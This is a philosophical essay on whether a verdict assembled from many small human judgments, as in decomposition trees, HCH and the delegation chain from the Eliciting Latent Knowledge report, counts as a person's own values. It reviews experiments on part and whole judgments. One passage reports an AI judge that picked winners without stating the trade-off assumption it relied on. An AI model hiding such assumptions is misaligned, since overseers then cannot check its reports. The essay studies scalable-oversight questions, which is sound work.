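A strong holist can still argue that new values seem to appear whenever we can take in something larger. Someone who could consider only single moments would know about pleasure and pain but not about redeeming a failure, and someone who could consider only single lives would know nothing of justice. It would be a coincidence if new values stopped appearing exactly where human comprehension ends. The defender can answer that we can state these larger values briefly and recognize them in small examples, as we can recognize justice in a village. But we picked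 these examples because we already understood the values, so they are weak evidence about values that nobody has understood yet. The holist's argument makes strong holism a serious possibility, though not a likely one for familiar matters such as slavery, poverty and pain, which people can recognize in a village.

Dancy's view could also lead to strong holism in another way. If context can change a feature's value in endlessly many ways, with no finite list of what matters, then no rule people could write down would be right about every society. Dancy accepts something like this about reasons. He would say that people judge well without such rules, by looking at the case in front of them. People may be able to do that with a promise or a friendship, but nobody can look at a whole society this way.

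### Whether there is a verdict to miss

This last point also creates a problem for the holist. If only someone who grasps the whole can have a verdict on it, then the woman, who can't grasp the society, has no verdict on it for the assembled verdict to miss. This reply denies that she has, or would have, a verdict on the whole, and it becomes stronger as the holist gets stricter about what counts as grasping the whole.

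The holist could say that she would have a verdict if she could take in all 50 million pages at once, but this appeals to the idealized judge again and so faces Kripke's objections.

Moore has a better answer. He believed that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing itself is like. On that view, the society is good or bad even if nobody could ever judge it, and an assembled verdict can be wrong. This saves the objection but changes it from the woman's complaint that the verdict might not match her own to the complaint that it might not be true. If Moore is right, the verdict she would reach by grasping the whole could also be false, so it is no longer obvious why the procedure should aim to match it.

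A more modest holist could argue that a procedure can fail her badly even if she has no verdict on the whole. If someone showed her two pages that together reveal slavery, she would reject the society without grasping the whole, so an assembled verdict that accepts the society conflicts with a disposition she really has. This seems right. But the disposition concerns two pages, which are a part small enough to judge. A better decomposition would have revealed it, so a holist who relies on such cases has given up the strong form of the view.

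The reply therefore works against anyone who holds both that value depends on a person's dispositions and that only a grasp of the whole counts. But a defender who says there was no verdict for the procedure to miss can't also say that the procedure found out what the person thinks of the society.

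## What experiments show when part and whole judgments disagree

Researchers can compare people's judgments of an option's parts with their judgment of the whole when the option is small enough to grasp, such as a bet, a minute of pain or a legal memo. They can't do this for a society of ten million minds, because nobody can grasp one. When the two kinds of judgment disagree, each is sometimes wrong.

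### Two sensible choices that make a bad pair

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 150 students two decisions and asked them to look at both before choosing:

- A sure gain of $240 (A), or a 25 percent chance to gain $1,000 and otherwise nothing (B).
- A sure loss of $750 (C), or a 75 percent chance to lose $1,000 and otherwise nothing (D).

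Most students preferred A (84 percent) and D (87 percent). 73 percent chose that pair, and only 3 percent chose B and C. Adding up the money shows what is wrong with this:

| Pair | With a 25% chance | With a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 240 + 0 = +$240 | 240 − 1,000 = −$760 |
| B and C | 1,000 − 750 = +$250 | 0 − 750 = −$750 |

The chances are the same, but B and C together always pay $10 more. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combined bets to another 86 people, all of them chose B and C.

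People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to accept it when they stand to lose. But D is B with $1,000 subtracted from both outcomes, so both pairs contain the same bet. Someone who chooses A and D gets D plus $240, and someone who chooses B and C gets D plus $250.

A decomposition tree that gave each decision to a different reader would end up with A and D even if every reader reported her preference correctly. Voting on each decision would make this almost certain, since large majorities prefer A and D. Across a million such pairs, the loss would be $10 million.

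*Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) reports a repeat of the experiment in London with real money, using pounds and a hundredth of the original amounts. The researchers told participants a day in advance that they would receive £22, so that losses would feel like losses. They also surveyed the American public using large imaginary stakes.

| Group | Chose A and D when separate | Chose A and D when combined |
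|---|---|---|
| London, small real stakes | 28% of 53 | 0% of 45 |
| American survey, large imaginary stakes | 66% of 88 | 6% of 86 |

People clearly make the mistake less often with small real stakes than Tversky and Kahneman's figure suggests, but some still make it. In another London group, 34 percent chose A and D when the same small amounts were imaginary, so imaginary stakes weren't the main reason for the difference. The share rose to 54 percent when the imaginary amounts were a hundred times larger.

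Showing people the whole didn't always prevent the mistake. In another pair of bets from the survey, about half chose a dominated combination when they saw the decisions separately, and 29 percent still chose it when they saw the combinations. Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for this.

They also proved that the problem extends beyond these bets. Suppose someone judges each bet separately, and the amount she would give up to avoid a risk changes when the same sum is added to every outcome. Then some pair of independent choices will lead her to a combination of bets that is worse than another she could have had. Among people who maximize expected utility, only those whose attitude to a risk is the same however rich or poor they are will always avoid this. Their preference about one bet doesn't depend on the others, which is the separability that a sum of scores requires.

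### Choosing more pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way, but the hand then stayed in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The students then chose which trial to repeat.

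The long trial is worse if you add up the discomfort of each moment, because it contains all the pain of the short trial plus more. But 22 of the 32 students chose the long trial, as did 24 of 37 people in a second experiment.

The ending seems to explain the choice. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell noticeably in the last 30 seconds, 17 preferred the long trial. The other 11 students were almost evenly divided. In an earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people judged someone else's unpleasant experience from a series of discomfort ratings. They considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less bad than 2, 5, 8, even though the longer series is the shorter one plus five more minutes of discomfort.

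On average, the students rated the long trial as causing less discomfort overall and as less cold at its worst moment, and both ratings were wrong. They didn't say that they valued the better ending or that a less unpleasant memory was worth 30 seconds of mild pain, though either reason could justify preferring the long trial. Velleman similarly thinks people are right to prefer a life that improves. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if someone had offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, though they didn't test this.

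So the choice was probably a mistake for most of these students, but that doesn't show that endings never matter. Kahneman and colleagues were unsure about the medical version of the case. If a doctor described a procedure with extra, milder pain at the end, few patients would agree to it just to have a better memory. But patients who had been through both versions would generally choose the longer one again, and we usually trust experience more than a description. The researchers thought there might be no simple answer to which preference should count.

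The two experiments also differ in how much of the whole people could see. The combined bets fit on two lines. The students couldn't feel 90 seconds of cold water all at once, so they judged it from memory, a poor summary that seems to have kept mainly the worst moment and the last one. Since larger options are harder to keep in view, this is a point in favour of decomposition.

### Estimating numbers in parts

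Mistakes are easier to identify when there is a right answer. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon asked 151 students to estimate up to five quantities (*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, 1975). Half estimated each quantity directly. The others estimated its parts, such as the number of smokers and how much they smoked, and the researchers combined these into an answer. The table covers one group of 50 students. An error of 10 means the typical answer was ten times too high or too low.

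| Quantity | Right answer | Error, direct | Error, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| American families | 57 million | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | 2.7 million | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film used in a year | 51 million | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced in a year | 1.8 billion | 18.0 | 7.4 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831.3 | 147.8 |

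Splitting helped most with the quantities the students knew least about. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it generally improves estimates, but Armstrong later found that this was too optimistic. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested splitting on ten quantities with 280 people. For the six very large quantities, splitting reduced the typical error by a factor of roughly 20 in the median case. With car accidents, for example, the error fell from 93 to 1.9. But splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four small quantities, including yearly immigration from Argentina, where the error rose from 4.9 to 46.8.

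People were about as unsure of the parts of the immigration question as of the total, so splitting gave them more chances to go wrong. Errors in the same direction also multiply. If two parts are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). With ten such parts, the product is more than six times the right answer. MacGregor's review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* similarly advises splitting mainly when the quantity is very uncertain, for instance because it runs into the millions or uses an unfamiliar unit.

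The number of minds that suffer in the proposed society would be this kind of quantity, so a tree should estimate it better than a person guessing from a digest.

### Criteria and overall winners

People who evaluate AI systems now face the same choice between judging the parts and judging the whole. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a shift from single overall scores to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks separately.

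*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of part and whole judgments. It analyses 30,425 comparisons between AI models in which people judged task performance, communication style, smoothness of interaction, and trust and safety, and also chose an overall winner, with ties allowed. The table excludes overall ties and shows how often the overall winner was not the model that most criteria favoured.

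| How the four criteria divided | Comparisons | Overall winner went the other way |
|---|---|---|
| None against the favourite | 22,437 | 0.9% |
| Three to one | 723 | 3.9% |
| Two to one, with one tie | 2,002 | 13.1% |

When people's criteria don't conflict, their overall verdicts rarely contradict them. But in about 22 percent of comparisons, the criteria conflicted or were all tied, and someone had to add a rule about trade-offs to pick a winner.

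The close agreement in the first row may also make decomposition look better than it is. People who like an answer overall may score it higher on every part, so the part scores would reflect their overall judgment. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports this among experts who rated AI answers about mental health. They were supposed to rate several factors separately but relied on an overall impression of risk. One expert gave 92 percent of the answers the same score for boundaries.

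In a tree, different people usually judge the parts and the whole, and this greatly affects how often the judgments disagree. Pan and colleagues used a second dataset, in which four people judged each pair of AI answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They looked at 2,707 cases where the criteria scores gave a clear winner both when they came from one rater and when they were averaged over the other three. The rater's own scores contradicted her overall choice in 0.6 percent of cases, and the others' scores contradicted it in 28.8 percent. The woman who has to decide about the society would be relying on other people's scores, unless all 5 million leaf readers are copies of her.

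Pan and colleagues also tried to learn each rater's trade-offs from up to four earlier pairs on which her criteria conflicted. They kept every set of weights that fitted her choices and made a prediction only when all the sets agreed. For 2 of the 80 raters, no weights fitted. The method made predictions for another 110 cases, but among those with an overall winner, 15 percent of the predictions were wrong. A rule that fits a few small conflicts can therefore fail on the next one, even when that conflict is no larger.

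An AI that combines the answers may also add a trade-off without saying so. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol pairs of answers with conflicting criteria and no rule for trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 of 400 trials. In 119 of those 176, it didn't state the assumption it needed to choose one.

### Which method comes closer to expert judgment

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. They had prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to answer each task at three levels of quality, so they knew how the attorneys should rank the answers. The attorneys either scored answers on a detailed rubric written by legal experts or simply chose the better of two answers.

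The overall choices matched the intended order much more closely than the rubric scores did. In individual comparisons, the answer meant to be better won 66.9 percent of the time with overall choices and 54.2 percent with rubric scores. After the researchers combined the judgments on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for overall choices and 0.150 for rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The overall choices also took less than half as much time.

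This is strong evidence against that rubric, but weaker evidence against judging parts in general. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, points out that prompting made the answers better or worse in every respect at once, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, which is what a rubric is meant to detect. The attorneys also compared two answers in one condition and scored single answers in the other. People are often better at comparing than at scoring, so this may explain some of the difference in results.

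In two studies, AI judges agreed with people more often when they used a rubric. In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a model agreed with people about the better of two sets of search results in 68.7 percent of 2,000 cases when it scored usefulness directly, and in 79.3 percent when it used a rubric. Giving all the criteria equal weight lowered agreement only to 79.0 percent, but leaving out the criteria for faults lowered it to 72.8 percent. At least for search results, the choice of criteria mattered far more than their precise weights. In *ResearchQA* (2025), which covers scholarly questions, experts agreed with one another about 84 percent of the time. The best AI judge fell short of this by 12.7 percentage points without a rubric and 9.6 with one.

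Whether a rubric helps or hinders probably depends more on its quality and how people or models use it than on whether the judge is an AI or an expert. Experts know what matters and AI judges may not, yet AI graders also did better with overall choices than with rubrics in Yang and colleagues' study.

In a larger study, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how much of people's preferences any list of criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts along with evidence of how people had received them, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or readers voted for a story. They trained one model on the texts themselves and another on the texts' scores for criteria that algorithms had found and put into words. They also estimated how much any criteria they had missed would add.

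Criteria captured at least 85 percent of the measured preference in code, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, creative writing and peer review. The share they did not capture was larger when more people took part in the judgment, and human annotators linked it to work that was novel, surprising or clearly written.

This gives the holist some support, since part of what people like seems hard to list. But Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown why the gap exists, and they studied the preferences of groups rather than one person's values. If novelty does make criteria less adequate, it will be harder to use them to judge a society of minds unlike any that have existed.

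### A test with experts and novices

These studies show that part and whole judgments can conflict and that either can be at fault. They don't show how often the two conflict in general, because Tversky and Kahneman chose bets that would produce a conflict, while most of the comparisons between AI models produced none. Researchers could call one judgment mistaken only because they had a separate standard, such as more money, less pain or the right number. We have no such agreed standard for the society.

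A more direct test would use options that experts can judge as a whole but novices can't. Competing contracts would work well, and the test could run as follows:

1. Five experienced lawyers read both contracts in each of 200 pairs and say which one a client should sign. They get no list of criteria.
2. Someone who hasn't seen their verdicts writes leaf questions that a person without legal training can answer from a page or two.
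3. Novices answer these questions, and a rule chosen in advance combines their answers.
4. A second group of lawyers answers the same leaf questions, and a second group of novices reads the whole contracts.

The experiment would first compare the verdicts assembled from the novices' judgments of the parts with the lawyers' verdicts on whole options. How often the lawyers agree with one another shows how much agreement we can reasonably expect. This experiment would test a choice between options, rather than claims about a text as in Ought's film-review experiment.

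The fourth step would help explain a failure. If the lawyers' answers to the leaf questions lead to the right verdict and the novices' answers don't, the novices couldn't judge the parts. If the lawyers' answers also lead to the wrong verdict, the fault is probably in the questions or the rule. And if novices who read the whole contracts do as well as the tree, splitting the judgment into parts didn't help.

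With 200 pairs and about 80 percent agreement, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a large gap. The cost also seems manageable, since Yang and colleagues value the attorney time for their roughly 3,000 judgments at $48,500.

But lawyers are experts on what a clause does, not on how much risk a client should accept. A disagreement between lawyers and novices could therefore come from their values rather than from splitting the document into parts. A better test of value judgments would use the same people twice. They could judge separate parts of a 300-page plan for a housing cooperative they might join, wait a month, and then read the whole plan and decide whether they would want to live there. If their two verdicts conflict, the researchers could show them both verdicts and ask which one they stand by, and why.

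Repeating this with plans of 30, 100 and 300 pages would show whether conflicts become more common as options get longer. Even if the rate stayed flat up to 300 pages, it could still rise or fall beyond that, and the description of the society is about 170,000 times as long as the longest of these plans.

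## Whether the assembled verdict is the person's own

People who judge a housing plan in parts and then as a whole can compare the two verdicts and say which they stand by. The woman who has to decide about the society has only the verdict assembled from the parts, so she can't make that comparison. She can only ask why she should regard that verdict as her own.

### Finding a verdict or defining one

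The evidence reading is that her values already settle whether the society is acceptable, and the tree is a way to find out, as a thermometer is for temperature. The definition reading is that calling the society acceptable by her values just means that the tree, run properly, would lead to acceptance, and nothing settles the matter beforehand.

Plato's *Euthyphro* contains an early version of this dispute. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious actions. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes an action pious, while Socrates thinks its piety doesn't depend on how the gods respond. Crispin Wright named such disagreements the "Euthyphro Contrast", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Similarly, two people could agree that the tree leads to acceptance exactly when a society fits the woman's values, and still disagree about which explains the other.

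The difference matters when two runs of the tree, with different numbers of readers, give opposite verdicts. On the evidence reading, at least one verdict is wrong, and it makes sense to pay for more readers because they should make the result more accurate. On the definition reading, more readers would not make the result more accurate, because a larger tree would replace the old standard with a new one.

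A defender of the evidence reading has to show that a verdict already exists and that the tree tends to find it. The finitude problem threatens the first claim, since the person's dispositions may not extend to options she can't comprehend. A defender of the definition reading doesn't need an earlier verdict, but still faces the finitude problem as a choice between definitions. Countless other trees agree with this one about every village but disagree with it about larger societies, and the defender has to explain why this one defines the person's values.

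### Why some dispositions should count

Guardo argues that even if composite dispositions solve the finitude problem for addition, as Warren hoped, another problem remains. A woman may be disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57 sober, and 115 when asked drunk. She has both dispositions now, even if she never drinks, so we still need to explain why only the sober one should determine what she means.

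Guardo calls this the privilege argument. Unlike Kripke's objections about finitude and mistakes, it applies even to a theory that gives every word its right meaning. In Guardo's view, Warren has shown at most that if the dispositions he picks out determine meaning, then we aren't hopelessly wrong about how to use our words. Warren still has to show that they do. Scientists routinely meet this kind of demand, for example by citing brain scans and patients with brain damage to support the claim that the neocortex stores general knowledge.

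The defender can't reply that the sober answer is the right one, because that depends on what the woman means by "+". An appeal to ideal conditions isn't much better. A diamond cup would break if someone first gave it the structure of ordinary glass, but we learn nothing from this about the cup as it is. Guardo thinks we learn equally little about what she means now from what she would say with an enlarged brain. We could leave her brain alone and give her a very long life with plenty of paper, but some people would still make mistakes they never corrected. If we keep adjusting the conditions until she gives the sum, our argument is circular in the way Kripke described.

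The defender's last option is to appeal to the conditions in which people usually speak and to add composite dispositions for the largest sums. Guardo answers that a person with a composite disposition is like someone who has bought the bricks for a house but not the house. If she could just about finish a sum but would reliably get it wrong, she has a real disposition to give the wrong answer and only the parts of a disposition to give the right one. It is hard to see why the parts should count for more.

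This is a serious problem for the tree. Suppose the woman would refuse the society after a week with the fifty-page digest, but her answers to the leaf questions would combine into an acceptance. Her disposition to refuse is real, while the acceptance consists of many small dispositions and somebody's rule for combining them. By Guardo's standard, the refusal is more her own verdict than the acceptance is.

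The defender can say that she would be refusing the digest, which leaves out nearly everything in the society. If she had read only the back cover of a novel, we would discount her opinion of it without assuming anything about her taste. This seems right, but it excludes only responses based on missing facts or misunderstandings. It doesn't help us choose between two sets of leaf questions that she would answer with equal understanding.

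### Mistakes without a standard

Trees also need a way to discount bad answers, because readers get tired and misread things. For addition, Warren counts only the answers a person gives in what Berg calls standard conditions. These conditions are met when nothing interferes with her thinking, she gives the answer in the great majority of situations, and she keeps giving it when she checks again. To define interference, Warren appeals to the conditions in which our mental abilities evolved. Berg's example is oxygen, which affects how people think but doesn't interfere, since humans evolved breathing it.

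Berg argues that appealing to these conditions assumes what it is supposed to explain. Warren admits that people may still make mistakes in them, because "some rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net". Berg asks what makes such an answer a mistake. A person's answers in standard conditions can't be wrong if they determine what she means, so if she can make mistakes there, something else must set the standard.

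One of Berg's cases is a man who calls both elms and beeches "elms", although he knows they are different trees and that the word applies to only one of them. He does this consistently and in good conditions. We would say he is making a mistake, but on Warren's account he isn't, because by "elm" he means "elm or beech".

Leaf readers could do the same with values. Suppose they consistently rate a life lower when the mind speaks slowly, though each believes a slow voice has nothing to do with how good a life is. We would like to call this a bias, but on the definition reading we can't, because these answers define the woman's values.

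We could count only the ratings that she would keep after someone showed her the pattern. Berg rejects a similar proposal about words, arguing that if the man's usage had already settled that "elm" covers both trees, he would be irrational to change his mind when he learned the difference.

The proposal is more plausible for values. Her readiness to withdraw a rating is also one of her dispositions, and it may be part of what separates valuing something from merely reacting to it, so the standard could come from her after all. But she might withdraw the low ratings when she sees the pattern, then restore them after hearing a clever speech in praise of quick wit. We again need a reason to trust some of her dispositions over others before we can say which change was the correction.

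Berg argues that dispositionalists treat meanings as facts that people's answers track, when their theory was supposed to explain what makes them facts. They define meaning by people's answers, then correct those answers as if they were evidence of it. People who design trees can easily make the same mistake when they add a vote or a second check. Checking for misread pages is fine because the text determines the correct reading, but checking for wrong value judgments assumes that the person's values had already determined the answer.

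### Two trees for one society

Suppose the woman is given two reasonable trees for the same 50 million pages. In one, each leaf reader gets the pages about two minds. In the other, an AI has sorted the pages by subject, and each leaf reader gets ten pages about one custom. Every reader is a copy of the woman, and none misreads anything. Both trees use the same combination rule, which is to accept the society unless a reader objects.

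When a mind's friend dies, the mind may ask to have its memories of the friend removed. Nobody forces it to, and it always feels better afterwards. Every mind in the society makes this choice, so within a year of a death nobody remembers the one who died.

| | Tree of lives | Tree of customs |
|---|---|---|
| A reader's pages | Two minds | One custom |
| The leaf question | Do you object to how these minds live? | Do you object to this custom? |
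| What she thinks about forgetting | A grieving mind chose relief and got it | A whole people forgets its dead |
| Objections | None | One |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

The readers in the tree of lives might not change their answers even if they learned that everyone else forgets too. Each reader could reasonably think that this mind is entitled to relief whatever the others do, and that it would be a lot to ask one more mind to grieve just to keep a memory alive. The woman simply responds differently to a single choice than to the custom that millions of such choices add up to.

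She could decide which tree to use by considering a village of fifty minds with the same custom. The two trees disagree about the village too, but she can judge it as a whole. If she firmly rejects it, she has a good reason to prefer the tree of customs, at least on this point. Asking which tree's verdict on the original option is right would not help, because she was using the trees to find that out.

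That doesn't make the tree of customs the right one in general, since a custom can look harmless when described and still ruin somebody's life. So she might use both trees and reject the society if a reader in either one objects. Someone could then suggest also splitting the pages by generation, by friendship or by town, and each new split may bring out a new objection. With enough splits, she would reject every society, including her own. She therefore has to decide which objections matter and how much, and she can test her decision only on cases small enough to judge as a whole.

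So her choice between trees settles disagreements that also show up in a village, but for disagreements that appear only in very large societies, choosing a tree raises the same problem again. Her choice may also depend on how someone presents it. She might favour the tree of lives after hearing that a society is only as good as the lives in it, and the tree of customs after reading about the village. Guardo's question about which dispositions should count applies here too.

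### Whether the tree is an enhanced judge

Decomposition was meant to avoid idealizing the judge, and each reader is an ordinary person who works for only a few minutes. But the assembled verdict may be one that no ordinary person could reach alone, so critics can argue that the tree as a whole is still an idealized judge.

The clearest case is HCH, in which a person consults copies of herself who can consult further copies. When Christiano introduced it in 2016, he called it the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, which is also what philosophers use an idealized judge to do. In the discussion of his proposal, one participant guessed that a tree of copies with ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each person to think could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity. That tree would involve about 1.1 billion days of work, or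 three million years. Nobody could live through that, and a person who can draw on that much thinking is hardly an ordinary judge.

The person at the top might also accept things that the woman would reject today. Suppose the answers from below persuade her that a people loses nothing by forgetting its dead. She may have learned something, or a long chain of arguments may have worn her down. In either case, she would probably say afterward that she had learned something.

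HCH may not even have a definite answer. If everyone passes the question on unchanged, nobody ever works on it. Another participant imagined a reply so persuasive that anyone who reads it gives the same reply. Copies who all give it to one another would fit the definition of HCH just as well as copies who think for themselves. The usual remedy is to make every line of questions end, for instance by limiting the number of levels. But someone has to choose the limit, and a tree with nine levels may lead to a different verdict from a tree with eight.

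There is also a good case that the verdict is the person's own. The enlarged brain was a problem because it belonged to someone else, and the diamond cup shows why that matters. In a tree, nobody changes the woman's brain before asking her anything. She is already disposed to respond in some way if shown five short answers, just as she is to a letter she hasn't opened. People can also test parts of a tree, or run a whole one with real readers, while nobody can find out what a brain the size of the universe would say. And we don't usually think a court or a company is an enhanced person just because it can do more than any of its members.

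However, that comparison raises a problem, because a court's verdict belongs to the court. If the tree is only an institution, the woman still needs a reason to adopt its verdict as her own.

The tree improves on the enlarged brain, since we know much better what ordinary people would do with small questions. But Kripke's charge of circularity still applies, because someone has to choose the right organization, just as someone had to choose the right brain.

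### Making the verdict hers by endorsing the procedure

Perhaps the woman can make the verdict hers by choosing the procedure. If she understands how the tree works and agrees to abide by the result, the verdict is hers in the way a contract is hers. This directly answers the privilege argument, because the leaf answers count if she decides they do.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has defended something close to this. In 2021 he examined the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of them would value, and concluded that no hypothetical self has authority over anyone who doesn't choose to grant it. In his view, we can use such selves as advisers and trust them to different degrees, but eventually we have to choose, and the choice partly creates our values rather than only discovering them.

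Carlsmith also described several difficulties that apply to endorsement. The woman may be as torn about procedures as she is about societies, and telling her to use the best procedure would help no more than telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to use the best one. It's also unclear why her opinion of a procedure should outrank her other values. If a tree she approved of implies that she should give up something she cherishes, she could just as reasonably conclude that she chose a bad tree. And if her endorsement settles whether a procedure is good, it can't be mistaken, but people do endorse terrible procedures.

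To avoid this last result, we could ask what she would endorse if she were wiser, but that requires another idealized judge. It also isn't enough that she would endorse the procedure after going through it, because successful brainwashing leaves its victims grateful for it.

If she endorses the tree, she must also decide how binding its verdict is. Suppose the verdict is to accept, and then she reads about the custom of forgetting and is horrified. If she can still refuse, the verdict is only advice, and the final decision rests on her reaction to a few pages. If she can't refuse, she is responsible for the decision but may not value what she agreed to. Treating the verdict as advice seems better to me, though it means giving up the hope that the assembled answer is already her own.

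### A chain of slightly wiser selves

Instead of asking the woman about the society now, we could let her pass the decision to someone better placed to make it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes such a scheme in an appendix. It assumes that we can train an AI to answer truthfully when people ask it about things they understand. The scheme works roughly like this:

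1. The AI considers many possible futures and the people in them. The woman asks about them and picks the person to whom she would most like to delegate. This will usually be a version of herself from the next day or so, though she can choose someone else.
2. The AI predicts whom that person would pick, then whom the next one would pick, and so on for a long time.
3. The AI chooses what to do now by predicting how much the last delegate would like each action.

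Each delegate makes only a nearby judgment, such as the woman's preference for delegating to a self who has eaten over one who has missed a meal. But later delegates can learn things that she can't yet understand, perhaps including the condition that no human has ever been in. The scheme therefore handles missing concepts better than a tree does, because it openly drops the requirement that the judge stay the same.

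Small errors can add up. If one daily choice in a thousand is bad and nobody later corrects it, the chance of getting through ten years without a bad choice is about 3 percent. Christiano, Cotra and Xu accept this risk as unavoidable. They point out that people already live this way, since what we do today affects who we will be tomorrow, and the comparison is fair. But even if nobody makes an error, the woman approved only the first step, and each self after her might be slightly less troubled than the one before by a people that forgets its dead, until the last one doesn't mind at all.

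Someone could also interfere with the chain. In one of the report's examples, a person watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer, and five years later devotes himself to making paperclips. Nothing in between looks wrong to him. The proposed defence is to compare him with versions of himself who saw other advertisements. He would have had no preference between these versions beforehand, and nearly all of them think a world devoted to paperclips is bad, so the AI should distrust the version who disagrees.

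However, the majority isn't always right. If most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad without anyone noticing, the sane version would be in the minority. The report therefore adds a presumption in favour of conditions like those humans are adapted to. This is close to Warren's appeal to evolution, and Berg's objection applies again. We trust the people who breathe normal air because we already regard their judgments as sound.

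The three researchers don't expect an AI to predict in any detail what distant delegates would think. They think the AI mostly has to keep people safe and keep their options open until they work out what they want. That probably means not creating the proposed society yet.

### Declining or waiting

There may also be no fact about whether the society fits the woman's values. On this view, two good trees can disagree without either being wrong, and she should decline the society or put off the decision.

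If there is no fact about whether her values favor accepting or refusing, refusing fits them no better than accepting, so she still needs a reason to refuse. The best reason is probably that a refusal is easier to reverse. If she refuses this year, she can usually change her mind next year, but once the society exists, she could undo her decision only by ending ten million lives.

This caution has drawbacks. The society may be wonderful, in which case every year of delay would be a loss. A future without it is also too large for anyone to take in, so she would be choosing that future because it starts from familiar conditions. Waiting also has to be safe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* assumes that an AI can keep people safe and reasonably happy while it waits, and stresses that people who take the cautious path must be able to stay competitive. If a rival will create a worse society in the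 meantime, waiting may be the wrong choice.

She might not have to wait in every case. Carlsmith notes that idealized versions of a person could disagree about much and still agree that certain things would be a mistake. So she could reject a society when all the trees she finds reasonable lead to rejection, accept it when they all lead to acceptance, and wait when their verdicts differ, as they do about forgetting the dead.

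This rule is more useful for refusing than for accepting, because there is nearly always another way to split the pages that would bring out an objection. She also has to decide which trees are reasonable, though the exact list matters less if they all agree. Their agreement means little when every tree has the same gap, because readers will lack the concept they need to judge the condition that no human has been in, however the pages about it are sorted.
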